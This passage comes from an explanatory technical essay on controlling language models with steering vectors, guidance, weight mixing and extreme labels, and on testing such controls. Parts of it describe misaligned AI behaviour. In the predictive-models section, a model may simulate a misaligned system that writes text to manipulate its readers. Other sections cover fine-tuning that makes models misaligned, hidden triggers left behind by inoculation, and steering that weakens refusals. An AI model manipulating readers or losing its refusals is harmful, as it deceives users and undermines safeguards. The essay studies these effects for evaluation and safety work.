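Moderate guidance may also have the opposite effect, keeping samples in regions the model has learned well. In a small experiment, Bradley and Nakkiran trained a network on data with one dominant cluster. The network was accurate near that cluster and inaccurate elsewhere. Without guidance, it often produced samples where there should have been few. With guidance at w = 3, the samples gathered around the cluster, and the network's errors mattered less. Some of the improvement from guidance may therefore come from avoiding regions where the model is inaccurate, which would explain why moderate guidance helps but strong guidance doesn't.

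### How a steering vector works

Guidance requires a model trained with a condition, but a steering vector can be added to almost any language model after training, because the developer extracts the condition from the model's own activations.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used a common recipe. Take a multiple-choice question that tests for a trait, such as whether the model would rather have 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Feed it to the model twice, once with the short-sighted answer filled in and once with the patient one. At one layer, record the activations at the answer, and subtract the second set from the first. The average of these differences over many questions is the steering vector v. To steer the model, the software replaces the activations h at that layer with

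h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes towards patience.

The effect of steering strength can be measured along a line through the average activation for each kind of answer, with the patient average at −1 and the short-sighted average at +1. The vector v runs from the patient average to the short-sighted average, so adding αv moves any activation 2α units along the line. A strength of 1 moves the average patient activation to the short-sighted average, and a strength of 5 moves it to 9. If ordinary activations spread about half a unit around each average, that point is 16 times the spread away from the short-sighted average.

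Steering too strongly creates activations that no text produces. The later layers never learned to process them, so the output is usually poor or incoherent. The strength at which this begins varies, because an activation that already shows the trait starts closer to the limit of the range that text produces than one that doesn't.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested the chat versions of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen 1.5 (14 billion) on 40 sets of questions, with topics from political views to willingness to be shut down. They varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured, for each question, how steeply the model's preference for the answer that showed the trait rose as the strength increased.

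The effect varied widely between questions, even within a set. On several sets, steering pushed almost half of the questions in the wrong direction. An average doesn't show this. If half of the questions move 3 points towards the trait and the other half move 1 point away from it, the average is still a gain of 1 point.

Some of the variation was unrelated to the trait. The researchers had randomised whether the trait's answer was labelled A or B, and yes or no, so the vectors shouldn't have been biased towards any label. Some vectors still worked much better with one label than with another, and the label that worked best differed between sets. This bias explained much of the variation for some sets but left most of it unexplained for others.

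A vector also has to work under prompts other than the one used to extract it. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding instructions for or against the trait to the system prompt or the user's message. Vectors that had worked well before mostly still did, though the effects were weaker on average. The rank correlation between old and new results was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors transferred best between prompts that already produced similar behavior in the unsteered model, which is a drawback because people usually steer a model to make it do something it normally wouldn't.

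### Predicting which traits will steer badly

The two models tended to succeed and fail on the same sets of questions, which suggests that the cause lies in the trait or the questions. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for that cause in 36 of the sets by steering Llama 2 at a strength of 1. He extracted each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. Steering moved about a third of all answers the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the set.

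Two measurements of the extraction data predicted how well a vector would work. One is how closely the individual differences match their average in direction. A single vector can represent these differences if the questions about a trait all shift the activations in roughly the same direction. Otherwise, the differences partly cancel out, and their average describes few of them.

The lengths of the vectors show how much the individual differences cancel out. When all the differences have about the same length, the length of v divided by that length equals the average cosine between v and the differences. In the most steerable sets, a typical difference was about twice as long as v, which implies an average cosine of about 0.5. In the least steerable sets, it was more than four times as long, which implies an average cosine below 0.25.

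The other predictor is how well the two kinds of answer separate along the line from −1 to +1. They form two distinct groups for traits that steer well and overlap heavily for traits that steer badly. Both predictors correlated with the size of the effect and with the share of answers that moved the wrong way.

Braun also tested whether better extraction data would help. Adding questions made little difference, since about 150 were enough for a stable vector in most sets. He then tried seven ways of writing the extraction prompts, some with instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but none was clearly better than the others, and each moved 29% to 43% of answers the wrong way. He argues that for some traits no single direction describes the change the model needs to make, so no choice of v or α can fix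 the problem.

Developers can take both measurements before steering, so they can tell which traits are risky. However, Braun tested the measurements on one model from 2023 and on multiple-choice answers, where the whole effect is a change in one token. Developers can't use them to predict whether steering will shift the answer to a particular user's question the wrong way.

### Side effects as the strength rises

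A steering vector usually contains more than the intended trait. Suppose it has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the direction that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. At α = 1, adding the vector shifts the model's activations along that direction by a tenth of the vector's length. At α = 10, that shift is as large as the whole change was at α = 1.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that the vectors it tested partly aligned with a refusal direction, and that steering consistently changed how often attacks on the model succeeded. An operator who steers an assistant to be friendlier could therefore weaken its refusals without noticing.

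Overlap between steering vectors explains only a small part of their side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others, across 67 behaviours in three language models. The similarity between two vectors explained at most 23% of the effect that steering with one had on the other's behaviour, so a developer can't rule out a side effect by checking that two vectors are nearly perpendicular. The side effects do follow a pattern, though, and the study offers a forecasting method that ranks the likely ones and predicts whether each behaviour will become stronger or weaker.

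Steering reduces general ability less at low strengths. Braun cites a 2024 study of Llama 2 by Panickssery and colleagues, in which strengths of 1 and −1 lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only a couple of percentage points. Human readers and GPT-4 both judged the model's open-ended text to be worse at larger strengths.

Steering can badly damage open-ended text. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted answers. Their relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of prompt. Steering matched or beat prompting at producing personality traits and misaligned behaviour, but did much worse at imitating public figures, which takes knowledge. The averages pool all the trials, so they don't show how the damage grew with steering strength.

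*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested vectors for honesty and compassion on a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. Applying the same steering throughout also made this model less coherent at higher strengths. Two methods that steered more selectively shifted the activations in a more controlled way.

The steering strength α means different things in different studies, so no single safe limit applies to all of them. In the recipe of Tan and colleagues, a strength of 1 shifts activations by the average gap between the two kinds of answer. Other recipes scale every vector to a length of 1, which may be tiny or large relative to a typical activation. A strength of 8 in one paper can therefore be a smaller shift than a strength of 1 in another. Reporting the shift as a multiple of the gap, or of the ordinary spread of activations, would make the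 results comparable.

### Mixing the weights of two models

The strength can also apply to a model's weights. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, fine-tuned two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for each of five qualities: simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humour. One version learned from text at the high end of the quality and the other from text at the low end. If U₊ and U₋ are the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights, they built new models with

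weights = original + m · U₊ + (1 − m) · U₋

Setting m to 1 gives the trained high version, U₊, setting it to 0 gives the trained low version, U₋, and values in between blend the two. Setting m to 2 gives 2U₊ − U₋, which lies beyond the high version by the distance between the two versions.

Each model then continued 1,000 story prompts three times, and classifiers scored the continuations for each quality. All five scores rose smoothly as m increased from 0 to 1. The rise was nearly linear for simplicity, formality and politeness, while sentiment and humour levelled off near one or both ends.

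Outside that range, the trend continued for many qualities until m reached about −1 or 2, beyond which the scores changed unpredictably. The models' perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly they predict it, began to rise sharply at around the same values. The scores probably became erratic because the text being classified was becoming incoherent.

The usable range was therefore about three times as wide as the trained one. Most models did worse when asked for an unseen value by name. Perplexity also provides a convenient warning sign, since it takes little compute to measure and needs no classifier for the quality in question. But the limits come from one model and five aspects of style, so a developer would have to find them again for another model. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis also extrapolated only one quality at a time. When they blended several within the trained range,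 most had little effect on each other, but a few pairs interfered when one quality made up a large share of the mix.

### What zero strength guarantees

Setting a steering vector's coefficient α to 0 leaves the activations unchanged, so the model is identical to the original and every test of the original still applies. Leaving out a control tag gives no such assurance, because the network receives a different input and its default behavior depends on the untagged text it was trained on, if any.

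Guidance at w = 1 is ordinary conditional sampling, so removing the extra strength is harmless, but w = 0 gives the null condition, which is the same as a missing tag. Mixed weights usually have no neutral setting. Even m = 0.5 adds the average of the two fine-tuning changes to the original model, which is zero only if the changes are exact opposites.

Zero strength guarantees only the original model, which may still behave badly. If an operator relies on a steering vector to suppress toxic replies and a software update drops the vector, users get the toxic replies of the original model.

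The guarantee also makes the vector easier to test than a tag. The output probabilities change continuously with α, so a developer can start from a model whose behaviour is already known, raise α in small steps, and stop when coherence, refusals or the share of inputs moving the wrong way becomes unacceptable for the application.

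## What "better than anything seen" can mean

When users type a label that appeared in no training example, they hope that more of the control variable will bring more of the quality it stands for. Users who raise a steering strength hope for the same thing. The argument for requesting such a label has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The label measures the quality that the user wants.
2. The model has learned how text changes as the label changes.
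3. That relation continues beyond the labels in the training data.
4. Therefore an extreme label produces text of extreme quality.

Only the third premise concerns values outside the trained range. The first two can also fail for ordinary labels, and an extreme request makes those failures worse.

### What a high score is made of

Labels usually come from a classifier, and classifiers make mistakes. In the simplest description of a mistake,

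score = quality + error

Suppose that quality and error are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A text that scores 4 may be superb and fairly scored, or merely good and overrated. Because quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, the expected quality is half the score:

E[quality | score = 4] = 4 · 1 / (1 + 1) = 2

The other 2 points are error. Only about 1 in 430 of these texts is as good as its score. With a worse classifier, whose error has a variance of 3, the expected quality would be 1.

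A perfectly trained conditional model reproduces this pattern. Given the label 4, it writes texts like those that scored 4, and their average quality is 2. (A return-conditioned agent that gambles has the same problem, with luck in place of the classifier's error.) If the training scores stop at 4 and the user asks for 8, the model may at best extend the whole trend, to a quality of 4 and an error of 4, so that it exaggerates the features that inflate the classifier's score as much as it improves the text.

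This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, which suits control variables even better because it describes a statistical regularity that tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In the example above, the regularity only weakens, since each extra point of score still brings half a point of quality. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa make this point in a blog post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, and then show how much it depends on the errors being normally distributed.

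### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved what happens to expected quality when one selects texts that score above a rising threshold. If the error in the score is independent of quality and has much heavier tails, expected quality eventually falls back to the average of the whole corpus. If the error's tails are lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises forever.

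A text can score 10 through high quality, a large error, or some of each. If quality and error are both normally distributed, 5 points of each is far more likely than 10 points of one. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a score of 10 most likely comes from a single very large error. The table compares normal errors with heavy-tailed errors (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), both scaled to a variance of 1.

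| Score | Expected quality, normal errors | Expected quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two classifiers have the same mean squared error, and a developer who looked only at scores up to 3 could hardly tell them apart. Above 3, higher scores go with better text for one classifier and worse text for the other.

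One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to the word "catastrophic", because the theorem only shows that the result is no better than not selecting at all. The objection to the word is fair, but someone who asks for the best text ever written and gets an average one with a top score may well trust it too much.

Real scorers may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, and found that the scores looked mostly normally distributed. But a scorer with light-tailed errors can still fail if the size of the error depends on the quality of the text. In one of their examples, the scorer is exact for very good and very bad texts, but for middling ones (quality between −1 and 1) it adds normal noise with a variance of 4. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, yet more than 99% of the texts that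 score 4 are middling. Texts that score 4 have an expected quality of about 0.3, compared with 0.9 for texts that score 2.

A review posted under the blog post makes a broader version of this objection. A scorer usually works well on the kind of text its designers had in mind but can fail completely on other text, such as a research proposal that manipulates its judges, so its errors don't behave like independent noise.

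When a model rarely produces toxic text, most of its high toxicity scores can be classifier errors. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, applied several methods of reducing toxicity to a model with 1.4 billion parameters, then had people rate the output. After the strongest treatments, the raters judged that most of the continuations Perspective API still scored as likely toxic were not toxic. In the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further could teach a model to avoid the word without reducing hostility.

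Welbl and colleagues point out that a Perspective score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, not how toxic it is. A user who asks for 0.0 instead of 0.1 is therefore asking for text that is more obviously harmless, not for text that reads as if a kinder author wrote it.

### What kind of text earns the label

A model trained on labelled text also learns what a label implies about where a text came from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of a corpus is legal boilerplate, and that a toxicity classifier scores 40% of the boilerplate below 0.001 but only 1% of everything else. Boilerplate then makes up 68% of the texts below 0.001. Given a label in that range and an empty prompt, a well-trained model should write something like a licence agreement about two-thirds of the time. Nearly empty documents would have a similar effect. The output would be nontoxic but useless to someone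 who wanted a considerate reply. The problem mostly goes away if the prompt already contains half a conversation, since licence agreements rarely start like that.

The shares are made up, but toxicity does vary with the type of text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that highly toxic documents in two large corpora had higher measured quality than low-toxicity ones. Books were among the best-written material and were also the most toxic. A user who asks for the lowest toxicity, hoping for a careful writer, may be steering the model away from books.

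Quality labels have a related flaw. Developers often train a classifier to distinguish a small reference set, such as encyclopedia articles, from ordinary web text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, note that the ideal classifier of this kind gives a text x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref and p_web are the text's probabilities in the two sources. Suppose one kind of text makes up 10 documents per million in the reference set and 5 per million on the web. Its score is 0.67. Another kind makes up 1 per million in the reference set and 0.01 per million on the web, and scores 0.99. It gets the higher label although it is ten times rarer in the reference set. An extreme score mostly means that a text is unlike the web.

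Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on text selected with increasing strictness. For most reference sets, stricter selection eventually made the models worse at predicting the reference set itself. For two of the sets, the strictest selection gave worse predictions than no selection. Accuracy on a test of school science generally kept rising anyway, because selecting text with a high quality score is an effective way to exclude junk. A high-quality label can therefore be useful even if it doesn't distinguish good text from excellent text.

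The meaning of a top label also depends on who assigns it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with postgraduate training in writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared passages by people with passages by prompted AI models. The trained readers strongly favoured the human passages for writing quality (odds of 0.13 for choosing the AI passage), while the general readers favoured the AI passages (odds of 1.82). If each group labelled the same corpus, "best writing" would mostly mean human passages in one version and AI passages in the other.

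### How far the trend continues

Even with good labels, the relation between label and text may not hold beyond the training data. Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, studied this in diffusion models that take a target reward as their condition. In a simulation, the average reward of the samples at first rose almost as much as the target. It then fell as the target went higher still, because the samples drifted away from the structure that all the training data shared and the model had little data near the target region.

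A repeat of the test used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and a reward that favoured colourful scenes. One network estimated the reward and guided the images, while another supplied the true reward. Higher targets kept raising the estimate, but the gap between the estimate and the true reward widened. The pictures became more vivid and then visibly worse, a decline that the estimate alone would not have revealed.

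*Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (2024) reports the same pattern for a simulated robot. The robot's actual reward declined once the target passed 320, although the theoretical maximum was 400. In these experiments, the third premise held up to a certain target and then failed, and that point couldn't be determined from the request alone.

### Work better than any human's

A model could also continue the trend correctly and still produce something the user didn't want, because the most likely explanation for an extreme label may be a different kind of author. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues this for language models that work as predictors of the world. Such a model treats a condition as something observed, infers what probably caused it, and predicts what would follow. The paper's example is an exceptionally strong game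 of chess. In 1990 the players would almost certainly have been outstanding humans, but by 2022 a strong enough game must have come from a computer.

The effect can be large even if AI systems are only slightly better than people. Suppose the quality of human work and the quality of AI work are both normally distributed with a variance of 1, with means of 0 for human work and 1 for AI work. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a work above a given quality came from an AI system.

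| Quality of at least | If 1% of all work is by AI | If 50% of all work is by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 63% |
| 2 | 7% | 87% |
| 4 | 30% | 98% |
| 6 | 75% | 99.7% |

An AI author isn't necessarily a problem, but Hubinger and colleagues worry about requests such as one for a complete solution to AI safety, dated one year from now. Ordinary research is very unlikely to produce a solution so soon, so a predictor might infer that a misaligned system wrote the document to manipulate its readers, and output what such a system would write. This can be harmful even if the predictor isn't very intelligent and its training data contains no misaligned superintelligence, as long as the predictor assigns some probability to one existing.

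The argument depends on the model reasoning from a condition to its causes. Hubinger and colleagues consider this plausible for large models but offer little direct evidence. They report that a version of GPT-3.5, asked to continue an article about the future of AI, ended it by saying that "an AI writer" had written it. They acknowledge that this model's additional training may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI. A small network that has only learned to associate a quality tag with a writing style may make no inference about authors. Even a model that does reason about causes might infer a harmless one, such as the research field being further ahead.

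Hubinger and colleagues go through several ways to keep the predicted author human, and find a weakness in most of them:

- The user can add conditions that make AI authors less likely, such as a disaster that destroyed the chip factories. But suppose the model gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hidden AI system already exists and can fake any evidence. If the requested observations had a one-in-a-million chance of arising honestly, the hidden system is still 100 times the likelier explanation.
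- The developer can train only on text from before AI systems wrote much of it. This lowers the starting probability of an AI author, at the cost of all the recent data.
- The developer can remove AI-written text from newer data. Any text that the filter misses undermines the lesson that authors are human, and an AI system could also influence what people write.
- The user can ask for less. They suggest listing conditions from likely to unlikely, measuring how much the output improves at each step, and stopping when it no longer does.

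The last suggestion is the most practical, and it makes sense even if the rest of the argument seems far-fetched. Once a model is at the limit of its ability, a more extreme request can't improve the work, but it can still change the model's inference about the author.

### Training data that AI systems wrote

In 2023, the AI author was mostly a future concern. AI systems have since written much of the text on the web, so a model trained on recent data is closer to the right-hand column of the table. If half of the relevant text is by AI, even a request for slightly better than average work makes an AI author more likely than not.

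Automatic labels can strengthen the connection. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people and a language model rate 100 human-written and 100 AI-written short stories without knowing which were which. The language model gave every AI story full marks for creativity, originality, fluency and three other qualities. People saw little difference, giving the AI stories an average creativity score of 3.27 out of 5 and the human stories 3.16. For the human stories, the language model's ratings of surprise had a correlation of 0.01 with those of human readers.

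A single top mark is still weak evidence of an AI author, because the judge also gave human stories high scores. They averaged 4.43 for fluency, so at least 43% of them must have received a 5 if the judge gave whole-number scores. In a corpus with equal numbers of human and AI stories, at most 70% of the stories with a 5 for fluency would then be by AI. The bias also isn't universal. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a language model that judged how well documents answered a search query showed no strong preference for documents that another model had rewritten.

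Recent data makes AI authors more likely but also less mysterious. If existing systems already produce work at the requested level, a predictor has real examples of it, and the most likely author is an ordinary assistant whose faults developers can study. In fields where AI systems already surpass people, a request for superhuman work may still be in range. The original worry applies again when the label exceeds anything people or existing AI systems have produced.

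### Where the argument holds

Sentence length satisfies all three premises fairly well. A program counts words without error, long sentences don't imply a strange author, and a suitably built model can extend the relation to lengths it wasn't trained on.

Toxicity fits for a different reason. A text can't contain fewer than zero insults, and much of the available data is already near that floor. Welbl and colleagues found that 78 million documents in C4, a large web corpus, scored below 0.05 for toxicity, or 22% of the total. When they trained a model on these alone, the share of toxic openings that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 87% to 41%. A user who wants clean text can therefore ask for the cleanest label that is common in the data, and has little to gain from a lower one. Even within the range of the data, filtering made the model worse at predicting text. It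 did about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size, and its predictions worsened most on text about and by marginalised groups. A conditional model at least still learns from the rest of the data, which it can use for other requests.

Mathematical proofs that a computer can check fit the first premise well, because the checker makes almost no errors. The second and third premises may still fail, but the user will find out because the proof will fail the check. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this helps much in general, because a program can verify few of the things people want from a powerful model.

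The argument is weakest for open-ended qualities such as insight, originality and persuasiveness. Raters disagree about them, the top scores may reflect the type of author rather than the degree of quality, and these qualities have no natural upper limit. Persuasiveness is the worst of these to push to an extreme, because a persuasive text may also persuade raters to give it a high score.

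## How to test defaults and extrapolations

An extreme request can work on one model and backfire on another, so a developer has to measure each model's response. Suppose a developer has trained a model on texts labelled with formality scores from 2 to 6 on a ten-point scale. The plan below covers the main ways a user's input could depart from that training. An evaluator should run every test on the same prompts, so that any difference in the output comes from the formality tag.

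| Input | What the test can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| No tag | How the default compares with each trained tag and with an ordinary model | The default on other kinds of prompt |
| Each trained tag | That the control works in ordinary use and that the measurement detects the trait | Anything about untrained inputs |
| Unseen, misspelt and negated tags | That a particular wording causes a failure | That no other wording does |
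| Two conflicting tags, or a tag and a conflicting text | Which side wins for that pair | Which side wins for another pair |
| A sweep through 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, then 7, 8, 10 and 100 | Where the output follows the request, levels off, reverses or breaks down | The response beyond the last value or in wide gaps between values |

The untagged test should include short and long prompts, both neutral and hostile, because a model may infer the missing tag from the text. Testers should run it both through the public interface and directly on the network, since the interface may insert a default value. The untagged run also shows whether the model uses the tag. *Output-Space Search* (2026) describes a code generator that received numerical targets along with examples close to them. Hiding the targets left the score almost unchanged (0.658 against 0.664), so the control came almost entirely from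 the examples.

The trained tags can be used to test the measurement as well as the model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that a result without failures is not usable evidence unless the same procedure has caught the fault in a model known to have it. In the running example, outputs generated with the "bad" tag provide this check. If the classifier finds little toxicity even in those, a low toxicity score on untagged outputs is not evidence that the model's default is non-toxic.

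Nobody can test every wrong tag, so the choice of wordings matters. To find likely substitutes for their quarantine token, O'Brien and colleagues asked several of their models for synonyms and tested the most frequent answers. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) instead ranked prompts by how closely the model's internal activations matched its average activations on the training prompts. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model began to answer.

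An inoculated Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. Across all the prompts tested, the misalignment rate had a rank correlation of 0.89 with similarity to the training prompt in activations and 0.67 with similarity in wording. When the suppressed behaviour was writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24, so similar wording did not predict more of the behaviour. An evaluator could rank thousands of candidate prompts by activation similarity without generating any answers, then run the full test on the highest-ranked ones. This requires access to the model's activations and training prompts, and the evidence comes from only two Qwen models and two behaviours.

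### Measuring the response

Let r be the requested value and a the value that the evaluator measures in the output. Two measures describe how they relate:

- The mean squared error is the average of (a − r)² over all outputs.
- The slope is b in the straight line a = b₀ + b · r that best fits the results. It is 1 for a perfect response, 0 if the model ignores the request, and negative if the output moves the wrong way.

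If a model always writes one point more formally than requested, the slope of measured formality against requested formality is 1 and the mean squared error is 1. If its output scores 4 whatever the request, the slope is 0 and the mean squared error over requests from 2 to 6 is 2. The evaluator should fit separate slopes inside and outside the trained range, because a model whose output levels off at the edge of that range has a slope near 1 inside it and near 0 outside.

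Both measures work best when request and output share a scale. Most qualities have no standard score for their absolute intensity in a text. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024) therefore uses ten requested levels and scores the outputs by comparing them in pairs. An evaluator with only a ranking can still check whether the response is monotonic, so that a higher request never lowers the result.

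One check for a monotonic response is the rank correlation between the requested value and the output. Another divides the net change in output from the first value to the last by the total movement. Outputs of 2, 5, 4 and 7 have a net change of 5 and a total movement of 7, which gives 0.71, while a monotonic response gives 1. Noise creates small reversals, so *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) subtracts the amount of reversal that chance would produce. The ratio ignores direction, so the evaluator also needs the slope to detect a response that moves steadily in the wrong direction, which also gives 1.

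Such failures are common enough to test for. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares four existing methods of controlling flattery, three of which had a negative average rank correlation. With a steering vector on a Gemma model, honesty rose at moderate strengths, collapsed at higher ones and partly recovered at the highest. An evaluator who tested only the two ends of that scale would have missed the collapse.

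An average over prompts can also hide prompts whose outputs change in the wrong direction. Each entry in the table below is the average formality of many outputs from one prompt. The numbers are invented.

| Prompt (invented numbers) | Request 2 | Request 4 | Request 6 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job application | 0 | 4 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Weather report | 1 | 4 | 7 | 1.5 |
| Recipe | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1.0 |
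| Birthday message | 5 | 4 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Average | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1.0 |

The averages match the requests exactly, but asking for a more formal birthday message makes it less formal. The mean squared error over the twelve entries is 2.3, which is enough to detect a problem but not to locate it. The list of slopes does locate it, so the evaluator should report the share of prompts with a negative slope next to the mean. In Braun's experiments with steering vectors, about a third of answers moved the wrong way. If there are few outputs per prompt, some slopes will be negative by chance, and a second sweep of those prompts will show which slopes are really negative.

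Dubiński and colleagues had the same problem with their mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversations. Under the Python template, average misalignment rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but misalignment on a question that offered the model one wish fell over part of the range. They checked this by training six models at each of three shares, and the difference was too large to be noise.

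### Side effects and recent benchmarks

A model can hit the requested value but also change traits it was not asked to change. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) separates this error from missing the requested value by treating each text as a point whose coordinates are its measured traits. Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.3, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with the formality unchanged. If the model returns 0.6 for both, the difficulty is 0.1 too low and the formality is 0.3 too high.

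- The steering error is the distance from the goal: √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32.
- The miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, as a share of the requested change: 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.
- The side effect is the error at right angles to the request, as a share of the distance the text actually moved: 0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71.

In one benchmark, models rewrite 64 texts towards 32 goals each, and fixed formulas measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.45, compared with 0.77 for random results, and a median side effect of 0.72. Larger and newer models were better calibrated but had almost as many side effects. Requests that went against the usual pattern, such as making a text harder to read but less formal, had a steering error of 0.54, compared with 0.40 for requests that followed it.

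The side-effect score can mislead on its own. In a simpler version of the task, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model copied the source text unchanged for 13% of requests, which produces no side effects but also no progress. Reinforcement learning ended the copying and cut the average steering error from 0.30 to 0.12, while the average side effect rose from 0.15 to 0.16. All the goals lie within the range of ordinary texts, so the benchmark doesn't test extrapolation. Its requests are also fairly coarse ("slightly" or "much" more formal). Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* that control often gets worse as requests become more specific.

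In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (October 2026) compared 23 steering methods on two Gemma 2 models, testing several strengths for methods with adjustable strength. They measured whether the output expressed a target concept, and how much the steering damaged fluency, knowledge, reasoning, safety and other abilities. Stronger expression generally came with more damage. No method that acts on activations expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt without also doing more damage overall.

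The paper also tests the methods on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows how much three of the methods changed the smaller model's scores compared with no steering. Each score is on a scale from 0 to 2. DiffMean is an ordinary steering vector, and A-PSR learns how strongly to steer at each token.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
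|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

In other languages, the steering vector produced as much of the target concept as before, but it reduced the answers' relevance to the question by more than twice as much. An evaluator who checked only for the concept would have concluded that the vector transferred perfectly.

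### What 800 clean answers can show

Suppose an evaluator draws 800 different prompts at random, leaves out the tag, collects one answer to each and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁸⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.37%. At 95% confidence, the rate could therefore still be as high as 0.37%, or about 1 answer in 270. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers, so lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 answers with no failures.

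The limit on the failure rate applies only to prompts like those in the test. As Kaur points out, a model could fail on nearly every prompt of a kind the test doesn't include. However many neutral prompts a model answers cleanly, the results put no upper limit on its failure rate for hostile prompts, or for prompts containing the kind of hidden trigger that inoculation can leave behind.

Dubiński and colleagues usually collected 800 answers per model and system prompt, but from only eight questions, each asked 100 times. If 5% of all possible questions made a model fail half the time and the rest never did, the overall failure rate would be 2.5%. Asking 800 different questions would almost certainly reveal a failure. But with eight questions, there is a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that none of them can trigger one, however often they are repeated.

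The usual correction divides the number of answers n by the design effect:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. For 800 clean answers to eight questions:

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
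|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 0.37% |
| 0.01 | 402 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 73 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 17% |
| 1 | 8 | 31% |

The limits in the rows between the first and last are approximate, because the design effect formula describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. The evaluator also can't estimate ρ from a run with no failures, and has to use a run that had some, such as the same questions with the "bad" tag.

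Average scores have the same problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. By his formulas, 800 questions with one answer each give a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, while eight questions with 100 answers each give 10.3. On one reading test, accounting for related questions tripled the standard error.

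Software such as *evalci* (2026) can now do this correctly by resampling whole questions instead of single answers to estimate uncertainty. But such corrections become unreliable with few questions, and *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 as the standard minimum. Repeated answers are still useful for measuring how often a known problem question causes failures. For example, after Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned one model on 10,000 helpful conversations, the model's remaining misalignment under the Python template was concentrated in two of the eight questions.

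### Why one training run isn't enough

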